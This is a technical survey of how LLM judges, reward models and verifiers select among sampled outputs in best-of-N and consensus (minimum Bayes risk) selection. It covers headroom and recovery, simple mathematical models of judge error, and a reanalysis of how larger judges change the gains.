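# Do better LLM judges select better outputs? Judge size, judge quality and the gains from consensus and best-of-N selection

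## How a judge selects an output and how the gain is measured

A large language model draws each word or part of a word from a probability distribution, so ten runs on the same question usually produce ten different answers, some better than others. One way to get a better answer from the same model is therefore to sample several and keep one. The model that writes the answers is the *generator*, and its answers to one prompt are the *candidates*. A second language model, the *judge*, scores or compares the candidates, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The *grader* is whatever then measures the quality of the chosen answer (a person, an answer key, a set of tests, another model).

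The practical question is how much the chosen answer improves when the judge improves. Selection is a form of test-time scaling, which V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, define as using extra computation while a model answers, without modifying its weights. If selection gets better whenever the judge does, then each better judge improves the answers chosen from every existing generator without further training, though a larger judge still takes more computation to run. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, expected one kind of selection to benefit in this way as newer judges appeared.

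### Judges, reward models and verifiers

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They asked GPT-4 to compare two chatbots' answers, or to grade a single answer, and found that its preferences matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. An LLM judge typically writes a short critique and then a score or a verdict.

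A *reward model* gives an answer a numerical score with no written judgement. Developers commonly train it on pairs of answers to the same question, labelled with which one was preferred. In the usual method, described in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the probability that answer a beats answer b is σ(R(a) − R(b)), where R is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts R until these probabilities fit those preferences.

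A *verifier* has the narrower task of assessing whether an answer is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built one at OpenAI for grade-school arithmetic. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled a solution correct if its final number was right, even if the reasoning was faulty, and trained a second model to predict the label. On test problems they sampled 100 new solutions and returned the one with the highest predicted chance of being right. In practice the term is used loosely, and V and colleagues count both reward models and prompted judges as verifiers.

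### Best-of-N selection

The procedure of Cobbe and colleagues is an instance of *best-of-N selection*. The generator samples N candidates, usually at a temperature above zero, a setting that makes the draws more varied. The judge reads the prompt and one candidate, gives a score, and repeats this for the next candidate without seeing the others. The candidate with the highest score wins, and a random draw can settle ties. In symbols,

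$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} u(y)$$

where C is the set of candidates, u(y) is the judge's score for candidate y, and "arg max" means the candidate for which that score is highest. The cost is N judge calls per prompt.

*Reference-free* judging means scoring an answer without a reference answer to compare it with, and judges have often done it poorly. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions with answers from two weaker models, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials. GPT-4 could solve some of the questions when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it. With a reference solution in the prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. *Reference-based* judging, which compares an answer with a given one, also helps outside maths. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested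 11 open models as judges on five sets of human preferences. The judges picked the answer that people preferred 79.1% of the time with a reference and a prompt explaining how to use it, compared with 73.7% with the researchers' own reference-free prompt.

### Consensus selection

The trouble is that a user with a new question has no reference answer. *Consensus selection*, more formally minimum Bayes risk decoding or MBR, gets round this by using the candidates as references for one another. The method is much older than LLM judges. *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026) traces its use in machine translation back to 2004. The "risk" in the name is the expected error of an output if the right answer were itself a draw from the generator's distribution, and minimising that error is the same as maximising the expected score:

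$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y, y_j)$$

Here u(y, y_j) is the judge's score for candidate y when candidate y_j serves as the reference. Consensus selection scores every candidate against every other, which takes about N² judge calls for N candidates. With the 30 candidates that Wu and colleagues used, best-of-N takes 30 calls and consensus selection about 900. When they timed the process with only 12 candidates, the judging was still disproportionately slow. *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms* (2024) reduces the number of calls by computing only part of the score matrix and estimating the rest.

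Majority voting is the simplest case. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that the formula returns the most frequent answer if u is 1 when two final answers match and 0 when they don't. An LLM judge replaces the exact match with a graded comparison, which lets the method work on advice or essays, where no two answers are identical. When u measures similarity, the winner is the most central candidate in the sample (*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, 2024), but that candidate is not necessarily good.

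The evidence for references also comes from a different setting than consensus selection. Shi and colleagues took their references from GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of their 11 judges. In consensus selection, the references come from the generator and are as flawed as the candidates. Wu and colleagues even used one prompt that described the reference to the judge as "the best possible answer provided by a human expert", although it always came from the generator. The method relies on averaging over many such references to reduce the effect of each one's errors.

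A small example shows how the two methods can part ways. Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Candidate A recommends cold water and a mild detergent. Candidate B recommends the same and adds how long to soak the jumper and how to dry it. Candidate C recommends diluted bleach, in confident and well-organised prose. (Bleach destroys wool.) The judge scores from 1 to 5, and the scores here are invented:

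| Candidate | Scored alone | A as reference | B as reference | C as reference | Average against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | – | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | – | 3 | 3.5 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – | 2.0 |

Best-of-N selects C after three judge calls, while consensus selection selects B after six. The consensus formula also compares each candidate with itself, which would bring the total to nine calls, but leaving out these comparisons doesn't change the ranking if every candidate would get full marks against itself.

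Consensus succeeded in the jumper example because the generator was right two times out of three. On a harder problem that the generator solves one time in three, C could be the only correct candidate, and consensus would then reject it while best-of-N would select it. More generally, *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) says that which method works better depends on how good the generator is relative to the reward model.

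### What "a better judge" can mean

People use the phrase for at least four properties, and a judge can gain one without the others.

The easiest measure of a judge to state is its size, the number of parameters. Son and colleagues had judges rank solutions to research-level maths problems, where human reviewers had already established which solutions were correct. The GPT-OSS judge with 120 billion parameters scored a correct solution above an incorrect one about 71% of the time, against 69% for the 20-billion version. Yet the larger judge's top-ranked solution was correct less often, in 67% of cases against 72%. With about 70 problems, that difference comes to three or four of them, which is weak evidence that the smaller judge selects better but enough to show that size alone doesn't determine how well a judge selects.

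Most benchmarks of judges measure how often a judge picks the better of two fixed answers to a prompt, as determined by human annotations or an answer key. This rate is usually what people mean by a judge's accuracy. One test in *JudgeBench* (2024) keeps the judge's prompt constant and changes only the model, so that differences in the rate reflect the model. The answers in these pairs may not resemble those a given generator produces.

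A judge can also do more reasoning per judgement. In the maths test by Zheng and colleagues, asking GPT-4 to work through the problem before giving its verdict cut the failures from 14 to 6 out of 20. But reasoning first does not always help. Across the 11 judges tested by Shi and colleagues, agreement with people averaged 71.2% when the prompt asked for an explanation first and 72.3% with the plain prompt, a difference within the margin of error. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, put the critique after the verdict, so it could not influence the verdict, and this gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. They suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to a wrong verdict.

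The last property is how finely the scores divide the candidates. If a judge gives two candidates the same top score, the choice between them is left to chance. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, which tied two thirds of the pairs. A finer scale can make ties rarer without making the judge more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, ties became rarer in all eight settings, but the stronger of their two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, became less accurate in all four of its settings. Consensus selection gets finer scores without changing the judge's scale. A judge that gives whole marks offers best-of-N only a few distinct scores, while an average over 30 references can move in steps of one thirtieth.

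### Headroom and recovery

To say how much a judge contributed, one needs to know how much there was to gain. *Oracle selection* always picks the truly best candidate, and no judge can beat it. The *headroom* is the difference in quality between the oracle's pick and a random pick. *Recovery* is the share of that headroom which the judge's picks obtain:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{oracle}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

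Each Q is the average true quality of the selected answers over many prompts. A recovery of 0% means the judge did no better than chance, and 100% means it matched the oracle. Because the averaging comes before the division, prompts whose candidates differ widely in quality count for more.

Landesberg gives an example with four candidates of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The oracle gets 0.90. A judge that gives all four the same score picks at random and gets about 0.74 on average. The headroom is the difference, about 0.16, and the recovery is zero because this judge does no better than random.

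The same four numbers show why agreement on pairs can mislead. Suppose a judge's only mistake is to rank the 0.70 answer above the 0.90 answer. It gets five of the six pairs right but selects the 0.70 answer, which is worse than a random pick, so its recovery is about −27%. Another judge ranks the 0.90 answer first and the other three in reverse order. It gets only three of the six pairs right, no better than coin tosses, but its recovery is 100%. This happens because only the judge's top choice counts, and on this prompt nearly all the headroom comes from one candidate.

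Rearranging the definition gives the identity on which the whole question turns:

$$Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}} = \text{headroom} \times \text{recovery}$$

A better judge can raise only the recovery. The headroom depends on the generator, the number and variety of its candidates, and what the grader counts as quality. Raising recovery from 20% to 60% on Landesberg's prompt adds about 0.06 to the expected quality. If the four candidates had been so alike that the headroom was 0.02, the same improvement in the judge would have added 0.008. If every candidate is wrong, no judge can select a correct one.

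Sampling more candidates tends to raise the headroom, since the best of 40 is usually better than the best of 4, but it also gives the judge more chances to choose a bad output by mistake. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, Cobbe and colleagues found that the share of solved problems rose up to about 400 candidates and then started to fall, which they attributed to wrong solutions that happened to score well. Wu and colleagues made the candidates more varied by raising the sampling temperature. This helped up to about 1.0, after which performance dropped quickly because the individual candidates had become worse.

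In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a frozen generator wrote 4, 8, 20 or 40 answers to each medical or scientific question, one of two judges picked an answer, and a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the pick. They also recorded the grade of a single direct answer, the average grade of the candidates and the grade of the best candidate. The candidates' average stayed close to the direct answer's grade at every number of candidates, so the gain came from selection. The picked answer beat the direct answer by an average of 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 points with 40. These gains are probably larger than an ordinary user would see, because the study's scoring used lists of criteria written for each question. One of the two judges was also a smaller model from the same family as the grader.

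Comparisons between studies need to account for the baseline. Wu and colleagues measured their gains against greedy decoding, where the generator picks the most probable next word at every step. A greedy answer can be better or worse than a random candidate, so a gain over greedy decoding does not necessarily equal headroom times recovery.

The judge's scores can also be used to train the generator. Wu and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each training prompt, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and used direct preference optimisation to train the generator to favour the higher-scoring one. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the generator writes eight answers to a prompt and each answer's reward is measured relative to the rest of the group. Ties are a problem here too, because a prompt contributes no learning signal if the judge gives all eight answers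 the same score.

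## What simple models predict when a judge improves

A better judge can raise only the recovery, and by how much depends on the kind of error it stops making. A few small mathematical models show this using two or three numbers each. They leave out most of how a real generator and a real judge interact, and they differ on where a better judge helps.

### When quality is a matter of degree

Suppose the candidates for one prompt vary in quality along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ (the *spread* of quality). The judge's scores follow a bell curve too, and ρ is the within-prompt correlation, meaning how closely score and quality move together among these candidates. If the two are jointly normal, a candidate whose score lies z standard deviations above the average has an expected quality of

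$$E[Q \mid z] = \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,z$$

Best-of-N keeps the candidate with the highest z. Write m_N for the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Averaging the expression above over the winner's z gives

$$E[Q_{\text{judge}}] - \mu = \rho\,\sigma\,m_N$$

A random pick has expected quality μ, so the gain over a random pick is ρ·σ·m_N. An oracle has ρ = 1, so the headroom is σ·m_N. Recovery is the gain divided by the headroom, so it equals ρ, the within-prompt correlation, for any number of candidates. Landesberg derives the same result.

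The maximum m_N is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.04 for 30. With a quality spread of 10 points on a 100-point scale, the expected gains in points are:

| Within-prompt correlation | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| 0.6 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| 1 (oracle) | 10.3 | 17.7 | 20.4 |

Doubling the judge's correlation doubles the gain at every N. To double the gain by sampling more, a user with the weaker judge would have to go from 4 candidates to about 30. The model is very favourable to better judges, since each equal step in correlation adds the same amount to the gain, all the way up to 1. Those steps can look small on a benchmark, because under joint normality a judge with correlation ρ ranks a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 therefore moves the share of pairs ranked correctly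 from about 60% to 70%.

Raising the correlation by training the judge on more data may be slow work, though. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as a choice among independent normal draws by someone who has seen only M pairwise comparisons. They prove that the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2\pi M)\}}$$

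where K measures how hard the selection pushes (for best-of-N, about log N − 1 when N is large) and π is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit. If comparisons are the bottleneck and the gain is simply proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40%.

The assumption most likely to fail is that score and quality have the same linear relationship everywhere, including at the top of the range, where best-of-N selects. A judge with coarse scores violates it because outputs tie at the top. For GPT-5 as the judge, Landesberg predicted 27% recovery from the correlation but measured 21%, and attributed the shortfall to ties, non-normal tails and noise that varies with quality. The model did decently for its crudeness across five other judges, where recovery stayed within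 about six points of the correlation.

### When answers are right or wrong

For maths or code, quality has only two values. Let p be the share of the generator's answers to a prompt that are correct. A verifier accepts a correct answer with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and a wrong one with probability FPR (the false positive rate). If the system returns an accepted answer at random, Bayes' rule gives its accuracy:

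$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

It is easier to see what is going on in terms of odds. The verifier multiplies the odds of a correct answer, p : (1 − p), by the ratio TPR/FPR. With a TPR of 0.8, halving the FPR from 0.4 to 0.2 raises that ratio from 2 to 4:

| Share of correct candidates | FPR 0.4 | FPR 0.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 17% | 8 points |
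| 40% | 57% | 73% | 16 points |
| 80% | 89% | 94% | 5 points |

The better verifier helps most on prompts of intermediate difficulty. For this pair of verifiers, the gain is largest at p ≈ 0.26, where accuracy rises from 41% to 59%. On easy prompts, there are few errors left to remove. On the hard prompts in the table, wrong candidates outnumber correct ones by 19 to 1, and even the better verifier accepts more wrong answers than correct ones.

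Rejecting correct answers matters less than accepting wrong ones. At p = 0.4 and an FPR of 0.4, a verifier that stopped rejecting correct answers would raise accuracy from 57% to only 62.5%, since the odds ratio would go from 2 to 2.5. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that larger verifiers consistently rejected fewer correct answers, while the rate at which they accepted wrong ones changed inconsistently and often rose. If that pattern is general, much of the benefit of a larger judge comes from reducing the error that matters less. The paper also tested the formula on 144 generator–verifier pairs. The accuracy among accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy predicted the pairs' actual gains, and did so better with ten attempts than with three.

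That dependence on the number of attempts has a simple form. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, counts a prompt as failed when the verifier accepts nothing and gets

$$\text{success} = \text{accuracy}\times\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr),\qquad s = p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

where s is the chance that any one candidate passes. At p = 0.05 and with four candidates, halving the FPR moves success from 8% to only 11%, because the stricter verifier often rejects all four. The rest of the improvement in the table appears only with more sampling. With a single candidate, verification can do harm. In Iyengar's analysis of an agent fixing software issues, filtering one attempt per issue through an LLM verifier lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, since the verifier threw out correct fixes and there was no second attempt to fall back on.

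Drawing more samples also has a drawback on hard prompts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that an answer that passes only after many rejections is more likely to be a false positive. The rejections are evidence that p is low, and when p is low, the formula gives a low accuracy for the accepted answer.

One also has to apply the formula to each prompt and then average the results, rather than put an average p into it. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested selection on 512 grade-school maths questions with 32 answers each, of which 20.9% were correct overall. Selection got 77.2% of the questions right with perfect verdicts, 53.1% with 10% of the verdicts flipped at random, 28.7% with 30% flipped, and 21.1% with half flipped, about the same as no selection. For the 10% case (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.1), the formula with p = 0.209 gives about 70%, compared with the 53% measured.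 The questions were not equally hard, and on 23% of them none of the 32 answers was correct.

#### Graded scores

Most judges give a score rather than a verdict. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, extend the analysis to this case with the verifier's *ROC curve*. The curve shows the TPR for each FPR as the score needed for acceptance moves from strict to lenient. For one prompt, they prove that the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on p and this curve:

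$$\text{accuracy}_N = 1-(1-p)\,N\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{N-1}\,dF$$

The variable F is the FPR at a given score threshold, and ψ(F) is the chance that a random candidate scores below that threshold. The term subtracted from 1 is the probability that a wrong answer wins, meaning that it scores higher than the other N − 1 candidates.

With two candidates the formula reduces to something familiar. The gain over a single answer is p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, which is what pairwise benchmarks try to measure. At p = 0.4, improving A from 0.7 to 0.8 raises accuracy from 49.6% to 54.4%. As N grows, A matters less and less, and in the limit accuracy depends on the slope of the curve at its strict end:

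$$\text{accuracy}_\infty = \frac{p\cdot\text{slope}}{p\cdot\text{slope}+(1-p)}$$

This is the accept-or-reject formula again, with the ratio TPR/FPR measured only among the very highest scores. At p = 0.4, a slope of 4 caps accuracy at 73% and a slope of 20 at 93%. (If the curve starts above zero, meaning that some correct answers outscore every wrong one, the limit is 100%.)

Two judges can be equally accurate on pairs and do equally well in best-of-2, yet differ widely in best-of-30. Dorner and colleagues prove that results at small N put almost no constraint on results at large N. They also found an example on grade-school maths, with answers from a model of 1.7 billion parameters. Verifiers of 4 and 32 billion parameters did equally well with few candidates, and the larger one did better only when there were more. A comparison at N = 4 could easily miss the larger judge's advantage.

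Top scores are also more reliable in some subjects than in others. Iyengar compared selecting answers by ordinary LLM verdicts with selecting the answer scored highest by Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers. On competition maths, the answer with the top Weaver score was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the verdicts. On graduate-level science questions, it was correct about 43% of the time, less often than an answer selected by a single judge's verdict.

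In this framework, adding candidates never lowers accuracy if the ROC curve is concave, which means that a higher score is always better evidence of correctness. *T1* (2025) proves that, in a toy case where half the answers are correct, a verifier that rejects wrong answers more often improves best-of-N at every N from 2 upwards.

The accept-or-reject formula assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every prompt, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Judges make more mistakes on some problems than on others, and their error rates tend to be related to how often the generator solves the problem. Using pooled error rates, Iyengar predicted that nine judge calls instead of one would add 10.0 points on the science questions with 64 candidates, but the real gain was 4.8. Using each problem's own error rates together with its difficulty gave a prediction of 4.6. A calculation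 like the table above is therefore a guide to the shape of the effect, and quite possibly overestimates its size.

### When the judge averages over many references

For consensus selection, write the score of candidate i against reference j as

$$u_{ij} = q_i + b_i + e_{ij}$$

where q is the true quality, e is noise that is fresh for every comparison, and b is an error about candidate i that stays the same whichever reference the judge uses. A weakness for confident prose would be part of b. So would a mistake common to all the references, since it makes any candidate with the same mistake look good. With n references, the correlation between the mean score and quality is

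$$\rho_n = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2/n}}$$

If quality has a spread of 1, noise has a spread of 3 and there is no shared error, a single score correlates 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 with quality. Averaging 30 scores cuts the noise variance from 9 to 0.3 and raises the correlation to 1/√1.3 ≈ 0.88. If recovery equals correlation, averaging therefore raises the share of the headroom recovered from about a third to almost nine tenths. Adding a shared error with a spread of 1 lowers the correlation for the mean of 30 to 0.66, and using more references cannot raise it above 0.71.

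This suggests a more specific question than whether a better judge helps: does the improvement remove noise or shared error? The table starts from the judge just described and halves one or both:

| Judge | One score per candidate | Mean over 30 references |
|---|---|---|
| Noise 3, shared error 1 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Noise 1.5, shared error 1 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Noise 3, shared error 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
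| Noise 1.5, shared error 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.87 |

Reducing noise helps best-of-N a great deal but consensus hardly at all, because consensus has already averaged most of it out. The reverse is true of shared error. Consensus does better in every row, but it also makes about 30 times as many judge calls. If best-of-N used the same number of calls to score each candidate 30 times, it would catch up to the extent that repeated scores vary as much as scores against different references. Some of the shared error in consensus comes from mistakes that the generator's answers have in common, and a larger judge won't necessarily remove that error.

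*Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws* (Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) proves a related identity that doesn't assume bell curves. The squared error of the averaged score equals the average squared error of the single scores minus the variance among those scores. For the first judge in the table, this is 10 − 8.7 = 1.3. The variance is the gain from averaging, so thirty references that all give the same score are no better than one. The paper also shows that adding redundant samples need not improve selection.

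Independent noise is the assumption to distrust here. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 3,000 short reasoning items, each with a hundred human annotations. On one of the three datasets, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The effective number of votes among k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ is

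$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}$$

With the measured φ of 0.39, nine judges count as about 2.2 independent ones. In the first row of the table above, shared error makes up a tenth of each score's error variance, so φ is 0.1 and the 30 scores count as 7.7. If their errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, the scores would count as 2.4, and their mean would correlate about 0.44 with quality instead of 0.66. Consensus selection uses the same judge for every comparison, so its errors are unlikely to be less correlated than those of nine different models, although the references change from one comparison to the next.

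Verdicts behave the same way. On competition maths problems, Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of eight LLM judges. A majority vote then makes selection slightly worse whenever it multiplies the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. On the maths problems, going from one call to nine multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 1.05 and of correct ones by 1.03, with almost no effect on the final results. On the science questions, the vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and selection improved.

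### When the judge has the wrong target

In the models so far, adding candidates doesn't make selection worse as long as a higher score still indicates better quality. In practice, selection sometimes does get worse with more candidates, as Cobbe and colleagues found beyond 400. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025, presented at ICML 2026) describes this effect in a model simple enough to solve.

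The task is to predict a number y from an input x. A "teacher" with weights w_T defines the right answer, w_T·x/√d, where d is the number of features in x. The generator is a Bayesian linear regression that has learned from n noisy examples, so its answers follow a bell curve around a roughly correct value. The judge has weights of its own, w_R, and its reward is the negative squared distance from the answer those weights imply:

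$$r(y,x) = -\left(y - w_R\cdot x/\sqrt{d}\right)^2$$

The system draws k answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the answer's score. At temperature T = 0 this is best-of-k, and at higher temperatures the system can also pick lower-scoring answers. Judge quality is measured by the distance between w_R and w_T.

When the judge's target is close to the right answer, the error falls with every additional sample. When they are far apart, the error falls at first and then rises, so there is a finite best number of samples. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the generator's answers are centred on 97 with a standard deviation of 5. One random answer has a mean squared error of 3² + 5² = 34. With enough samples, best-of-k will select an answer almost exactly on the judge's target. If the target is 102, the error falls towards 2² = 4. If the target is 108, the error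 eventually approaches 8² = 64. It first drops to about 16 with four samples, because favouring higher answers initially moves the selection from 97 towards 100. By sixteen samples, the selected answer has overshot 100 and the error is about 36, slightly worse than with no selection.

In this model, a better judge lowers the error for a given number of samples and extends the range over which more samples help. With a perfect judge at zero temperature, the error shrinks as 1/k², so doubling the number of samples quarters it. A user who has only a poor judge can instead raise the temperature, so that selection follows the judge's scores less strictly. The best temperature for a given k falls as the judge improves.

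In this model, when the temperature is above zero, a judge with a target slightly above the correct value of 100 gives a better result than an accurate judge, because selection moves the answer only part of the way from the generator's 97 towards the judge's target. The most useful judge therefore has a bias that offsets the generator's particular errors, and measuring the judge's accuracy without that generator would not detect this benefit.

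Halder and Pehlevan looked for the same patterns in language models, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct answering grade-school maths questions and a prompted Mistral-7B as the judge. They found a best number of samples and a best temperature, and the best temperature fell when a more detailed prompt made the judge stronger. They present these results only as qualitative support for their theory. Their weakest assumption is probably that answers follow a single bell curve. A language model's answers to a maths problem tend to fall into separate groups, one for the right answer and one for each common mistake, so a judge can't gradually overshoot the right answer as it does on a number line. Halder and Pehlevan leave a careful analysis of distributions with several peaks as an open problem.

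Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming any shape for the answers. They describe the judge by ε, its root-mean-square error on the generator's own answers, and the generator by a *coverage* number C. If the ideal is one particular answer that the generator writes one time in a hundred, C is 100. For any selection method, there are cases in which it falls short of the ideal by at least

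$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$$

With C = 100 and an error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the minimum loss is 0.125. Either halving the judge's error or making the ideal answer four times as common halves this loss. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) likewise combines coverage with the ROC curve to calculate how far a sampling method falls short.

Best-of-N in particular gets provably worse in this framework once N passes a critical value, because a larger sample is more likely to contain one of the rare answers that the judge badly overrates. This is compatible with the result of Dorner and colleagues, because a concave ROC curve rules out such answers by requiring the highest scores to be the most trustworthy. An average error such as ε doesn't restrict where the judge's mistakes occur, so they could all be among the highest-scored answers. The bound is therefore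 a worst case, and Huang and colleagues note that it may be too pessimistic for real reward models.

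## Larger judges in consensus and best-of-N selection: the direct comparison

The models above show what happens when a judge makes fewer errors of some kind, but not which errors real judges stop making as they get larger. The most direct evidence comes from Wu and colleagues (ICLR 2025), who ran small and large versions of three judges in both consensus and best-of-N selection. They concluded that consensus selection "will benefit as newer and better LLM judges are developed".

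Their generators were Llama-2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Llama-3 chat models with 8 and 70 billion. Each generator produced 30 candidates per prompt at a low temperature of 0.3, so the candidates were probably fairly similar. The prompts came from MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4o graded every selected answer from 1 to 10 without a reference. Because its grades varied from run to run, the researchers took the median of three.

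The six judges came from three families. Prometheus-2 is a specialist judge, and its 7-billion-parameter version was fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, a general model. JudgeLM, with 7 or 33 billion parameters, is also a specialist, fine-tuned from the original LLaMA models. Llama-3-Instruct, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, was given only a prompt explaining how to judge. All six can score an answer with or without a reference, so the same judge could be used for both consensus and best-of-N selection.

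These are the average gains over greedy decoding across the five generators, in MT-Bench points:

| Judge family | Consensus, smaller judge | Consensus, larger judge | Best-of-N, smaller judge | Best-of-N, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 (7B, 8x7B) | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| JudgeLM (7B, 33B) | 0.22 | 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B, 70B) | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

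In consensus selection, the larger judge added about 0.11 points on average. This is a bit more than half the 0.18-point difference between greedy answers from Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. Llama-2-70B scored another 0.60 points higher. The gain from the larger judge is also small in total, at about 18 points across the 160 answers MT-Bench grades for each generator.

### The results for each generator

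The next table shows how much higher (or lower) each generator scored with the larger judge than with the smaller one:

| Method and judge family | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, Prometheus-2 | +0.16 | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| Consensus, JudgeLM | −0.06 | +0.16 | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.06 |
| Consensus, Llama-3 | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
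| Best-of-N, Prometheus-2 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.15 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| Best-of-N, JudgeLM | +0.05 | +0.08 | −0.11 | 0.00 | +0.09 |
| Best-of-N, Llama-3 | −0.06 | +0.11 | −0.04 | −0.21 | −0.03 |

With consensus selection, the larger judge did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. With best-of-N, it did better in 8, worse in 6 and equally well in one. The forecast about future judges rests on the consensus results, since the best-of-N results alone give little support for it.

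Wu and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for these scores, but the scatter in the table allows a rough estimate. The average benefit of the larger judge is 0.11 for consensus and 0.03 for best-of-N, with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.03 respectively if the 15 differences are treated as independent. The true standard errors are probably larger, since all the comparisons reuse the same 80 questions and six judges. Even so, the consensus result is hard to attribute to chance, while the best-of-N result is compatible with no benefit.

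The contrast between the two methods comes entirely from JudgeLM and Llama-3, though. With those judges, best-of-N barely improved on greedy decoding at either size. With Prometheus-2, both methods gained 0.11 points from using the larger judge instead of the smaller one.

Changing the method also mattered more than changing the judge. In every family, consensus selection with the smaller judge beat best-of-N with the larger one, most clearly for Llama-3 (a gain of 0.28 against 0.06). That comparison is a little unfair, because consensus makes about 30 times as many judge calls. Multiplying the number of calls by the number of parameters gives a crude estimate of compute. By that estimate, consensus with the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 judge uses about 3.4 times as much compute as best-of-N with the 70-billion-parameter one. Using the larger judge for consensus raises the gain from 0.28 to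 0.41, but takes almost nine times as much compute as consensus with the smaller judge.

### Why best-of-N gained so little

Wu and colleagues suggest two explanations. LLM judges may be too poor at scoring answers without a reference, or averaging over many references may smooth out a judge's individual mistakes. A third possibility is that coarse scores leave too many answers tied for the top score. These explanations are compatible, and the data provide some evidence about each.

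#### Judging without a reference

This explanation fits the JudgeLM and Llama-3 rows. If a judge's scores are almost unrelated to quality when it has no reference, a larger version may have the same problem. The explanation also fits the older finding that GPT-4 checked maths answers much better when it had a reference solution.

The difficulty is that the references in consensus selection are just more answers from the same generator, and agreement among these candidates is a useful signal even without a judge. Wu and colleagues also ran consensus selection with ROUGE, which counts the words two texts share and doesn't use the question or assess quality. It still gained 0.11 points on MT-Bench, about as much as best-of-N did with the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 judge. BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words in context, gained 0.08.

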